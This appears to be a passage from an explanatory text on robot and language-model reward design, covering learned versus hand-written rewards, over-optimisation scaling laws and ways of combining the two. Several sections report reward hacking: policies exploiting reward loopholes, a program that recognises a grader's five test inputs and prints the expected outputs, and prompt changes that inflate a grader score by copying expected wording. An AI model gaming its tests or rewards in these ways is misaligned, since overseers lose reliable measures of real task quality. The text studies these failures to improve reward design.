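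This advantage is useful only if someone checks the reward. The driving rewards had passed peer review at leading conferences and journals, yet most ranked a crash above staying parked. A learned objective can also be readable if it is a weighted sum of a few named features, but this works only if the features cover what the expert cares about.

### Reusing a learned reward

A reward that describes the goal rather than the movements that achieve it may still work when the robot or the object changes. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal bars. The robot had no camera, and its reward model received only the forces at the fingertips. The robot made 150 grasps per trial, and an expert rated some of them from −1,000 to 1,000, giving high ratings to grasps that held the box firmly without turning it.

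The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. It asked for more ratings in the third trial because a thumb joint failed and it had to find another way to hold the box. For comparison, the team wrote a reward for reaching a certain total force. With this reward, the robot lifted the box reliably in two of three trials but didn't keep the box in its original orientation. Orientation is hard to describe in terms of fingertip forces, but the expert could judge it by looking at the box. The team called its hand-written reward naive, so a better one might have worked as well as the learned one.

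The team then gave the robot a wooden pestle and the reward model from the first trial, which had used six ratings. The robot learned to grasp the pestle without any new ratings. The pestle needed different finger positions, but the forces of a firm grasp were similar. This was a single trial with an object of roughly similar size. A hand-written reward based on force could also be reused in this way, so the result doesn't show that learned rewards transfer better than hand-written ones.

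In *Simultaneous Learning of Objective Function and Policy from Interactive Teaching*, Celemin and Kober (2019) had a person teach a robot arm to keep a moving object in the centre of its camera image. The person indicated which way to correct the arm's movements and said after each attempt whether it was better than the last. After about 40 attempts, the researchers locked two joints that the taught policy relied on. The arm then had to learn the task again with its other joints, using only the learned reward.

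Over 20 runs, training on the learned reward worked better than training on a hand-written reward equal to −100 times the object's distance from the centre, even when the hand-written reward was used to measure success. But performance got worse before it improved. The learned reward was lowest in three areas where the object had paused during early, clumsy attempts, and higher in the corners of the image, which the robot had not visited while the person was teaching it. The new policy probably learned to move towards the corners at first because the reward there was mistakenly high.

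### Over-optimisation

The robot arm recovered because the centre of the image still had the highest score. Often, though, the highest score comes from an error in the objective. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and a fitted objective scores each with a random error. The policy with the highest score is then the one whose quality is most overestimated. The harder a program searches for high scores, the more errors of this kind it finds. Over-optimisation is the point at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

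*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this for language models. It used a large reward model in place of people to supply comparisons, and trained other reward models on them. It then optimised a language model against the trained reward models and used the large one to measure the true quality of the language model's outputs.

They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its responses have changed. If d is the square root of that divergence, the law for reinforcement learning is

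R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where R is the gain in true quality, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the errors reduce it later. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20. At about 148 the whole gain has disappeared, and the policy is no better than before training.

Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem of overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same scaling law fits these methods as fits those with a separate reward model.

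The 2022 study did not establish a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence, σ the spread in quality among responses, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit by only 38 percent. The useful divergence rises from 7.6 to 14.5, and optimising further can't raise the limit but may exploit errors.

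The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data. Real reward models do generalise to such responses, so the experiments are more important evidence than the theory. With up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. The judge was again a model, so its preferences were more stable than people's.

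Optimising an imperfect objective doesn't always make performance worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an objective that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

True quality can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task with Robometer, a reward model that scores visual input. Successes increased, but so did failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object, a problem that the success rate alone would not have shown. Training on the simulator's own check of task completion increased successes at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The rate of wrong-object failures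 was 9.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's check.

General-purpose reward models can make more obvious mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer and two out of five to one that had succeeded.

The usual remedy is to collect new answers about the policy's current behaviour and refit the objective. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation in language models, but each round helps less than the one before.

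### Written rewards have loopholes too

Hand-written rewards have the same weakness, but it comes from a designer's oversight instead of a fitting error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested the rewards that come with several standard robot simulators. On a humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies achieved more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers that scored about as well, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The loophole was therefore in the reward, not in the learning algorithm.

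In another simulation, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Only two people, both co-authors of the paper, rated the videos, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their opinion.

Human judges watching video would not necessarily solve this problem. The raters' judgments of task success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark for ordinary robot arms but only 0.36 for the assistive tasks, partly because contact force is hard to see. Viewers can therefore miss the same danger that a designer can miss by leaving force out of the formula.

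Language models that learn mathematics and programming often train against an automatic grader, which is also a hand-written reward. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to flawed reasoning that reaches the right number. A grader that runs five fixed tests gives full marks to a program that recognises the five inputs and prints the expected outputs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of this work, lists a mismatch between the reward and the real goal as a common failure.

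Exploiting a grader doesn't require training the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a program that tried variations of a model's prompt to improve it. One change raised the score for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by getting the model to copy the expected wording, but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

Better optimisers make such loopholes more dangerous. In some environments, a flawed reward works well until the agent becomes capable enough to exploit it, and performance on the intended task then drops sharply.

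Correcting a learned objective takes different skills from correcting a hand-written reward. Anyone who sees the humanoid hopping backwards can say that walking is better, and the program can refit a learned objective to that answer. To fix a hand-written reward, the designer must also work out which term allowed the hopping and how to change it without creating another loophole. But when the fault is in a quantity people can't see, such as the force on an arm, adding a term to the formula is easier than teaching people to judge it.

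### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to write the reward by hand and test it with comparisons. Knox's crash test uses one pair in which the better option is obvious. The alignment score uses many pairs, and using it in the spacecraft study raised the average success rate from 20 to 63 percent.

Another option is to keep most of a written reward and learn only the part that is a matter of taste. Muslimani and colleagues did this in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, they relearned only the weight on progress around the track, using 1,429 comparisons based on lap times. With a new loss that limits the influence of conflicting comparisons, the weight rose from 1 to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, the weight fell to 0.5 and the car became slower than before. Some comparisons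 conflicted with the rest in a way no single weight could fit, and they largely cancelled out the others.

For driving style, the team learned two weights from 118 comparisons:

| Style | Reward for overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | close to 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |

These weights are easy to read, so a designer can see before any car drives that the aggressive reward has almost no penalty for hitting other cars. Drivers trained on it collided significantly more often than drivers trained on the original reward, and they didn't finish in significantly better positions. A designer who read the table could have restored the collision penalty and kept the higher reward for overtaking. The researchers chose the preferred runs from measurements such as collisions, so the study shows how to adjust a written reward but doesn't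 show how well people judge driving.

Designers can also put a written limit around a learned objective. The program would then solve

maximise the learned objective, subject to force ≤ limit

A high enough score can outweigh a penalty but not a limit. If each extra newton subtracts one point and the learned objective mistakenly awards 5,000 points for pressing hard, a force of 3,000 newtons still raises the total score. The controller can enforce a limit directly, whatever the policy has learned. However, there is less direct evidence for combining a learned objective with limits than for relearning a few weights, and limits protect only against dangers that somebody has thought to measure.

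### One task, divided between the two

Suppose a hospital wants a robot arm that can scratch an itch for patients who cannot move their own arms. The work divides naturally:

| Part of the task | Who or what can judge it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never press dangerously hard | A force sensor | A written limit |
| Scratch the right place | A camera, once the patient has described the place | A written reward |
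| Use a pleasant pressure, speed and length of stroke | Only the patient | An objective learned from comparisons |

Twenty comparisons, each between two ten-second scratches, take less than seven minutes of scratching, and the patient needs no technical knowledge. A designer who adjusted the weights by hand would also need the patient's opinion after every redesign. In both cases the robot has to retrain when the objective changes, so most of its practice should take place in a simulator.

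The learned part still needs checking, because it can be wrong about pressures the patient hasn't tried. Suppose the patient has tried pressures from 2 to 6 newtons and preferred the firmer one each time. An objective that is linear in pressure keeps rising beyond 6 newtons, so the robot will choose the highest pressure allowed. A limit of 15 newtons might prevent injury, but that pressure could still be unpleasant. The robot should therefore try 8 newtons and ask again before going higher.

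How much of the reward to write by hand depends on the patients and the arm. If nearly all patients turn out to like the same pressure and speed, a designer can write those values into the reward, and later patients won't have to answer any questions. A written reward is also the only option for a patient who cannot communicate, although a nurse would have to choose the settings and watch for signs of discomfort. Learning the whole objective from the patient's answers makes more sense if the arm is too weak to hurt anyone and has no sensor that can distinguish a good scratch from a bad one.
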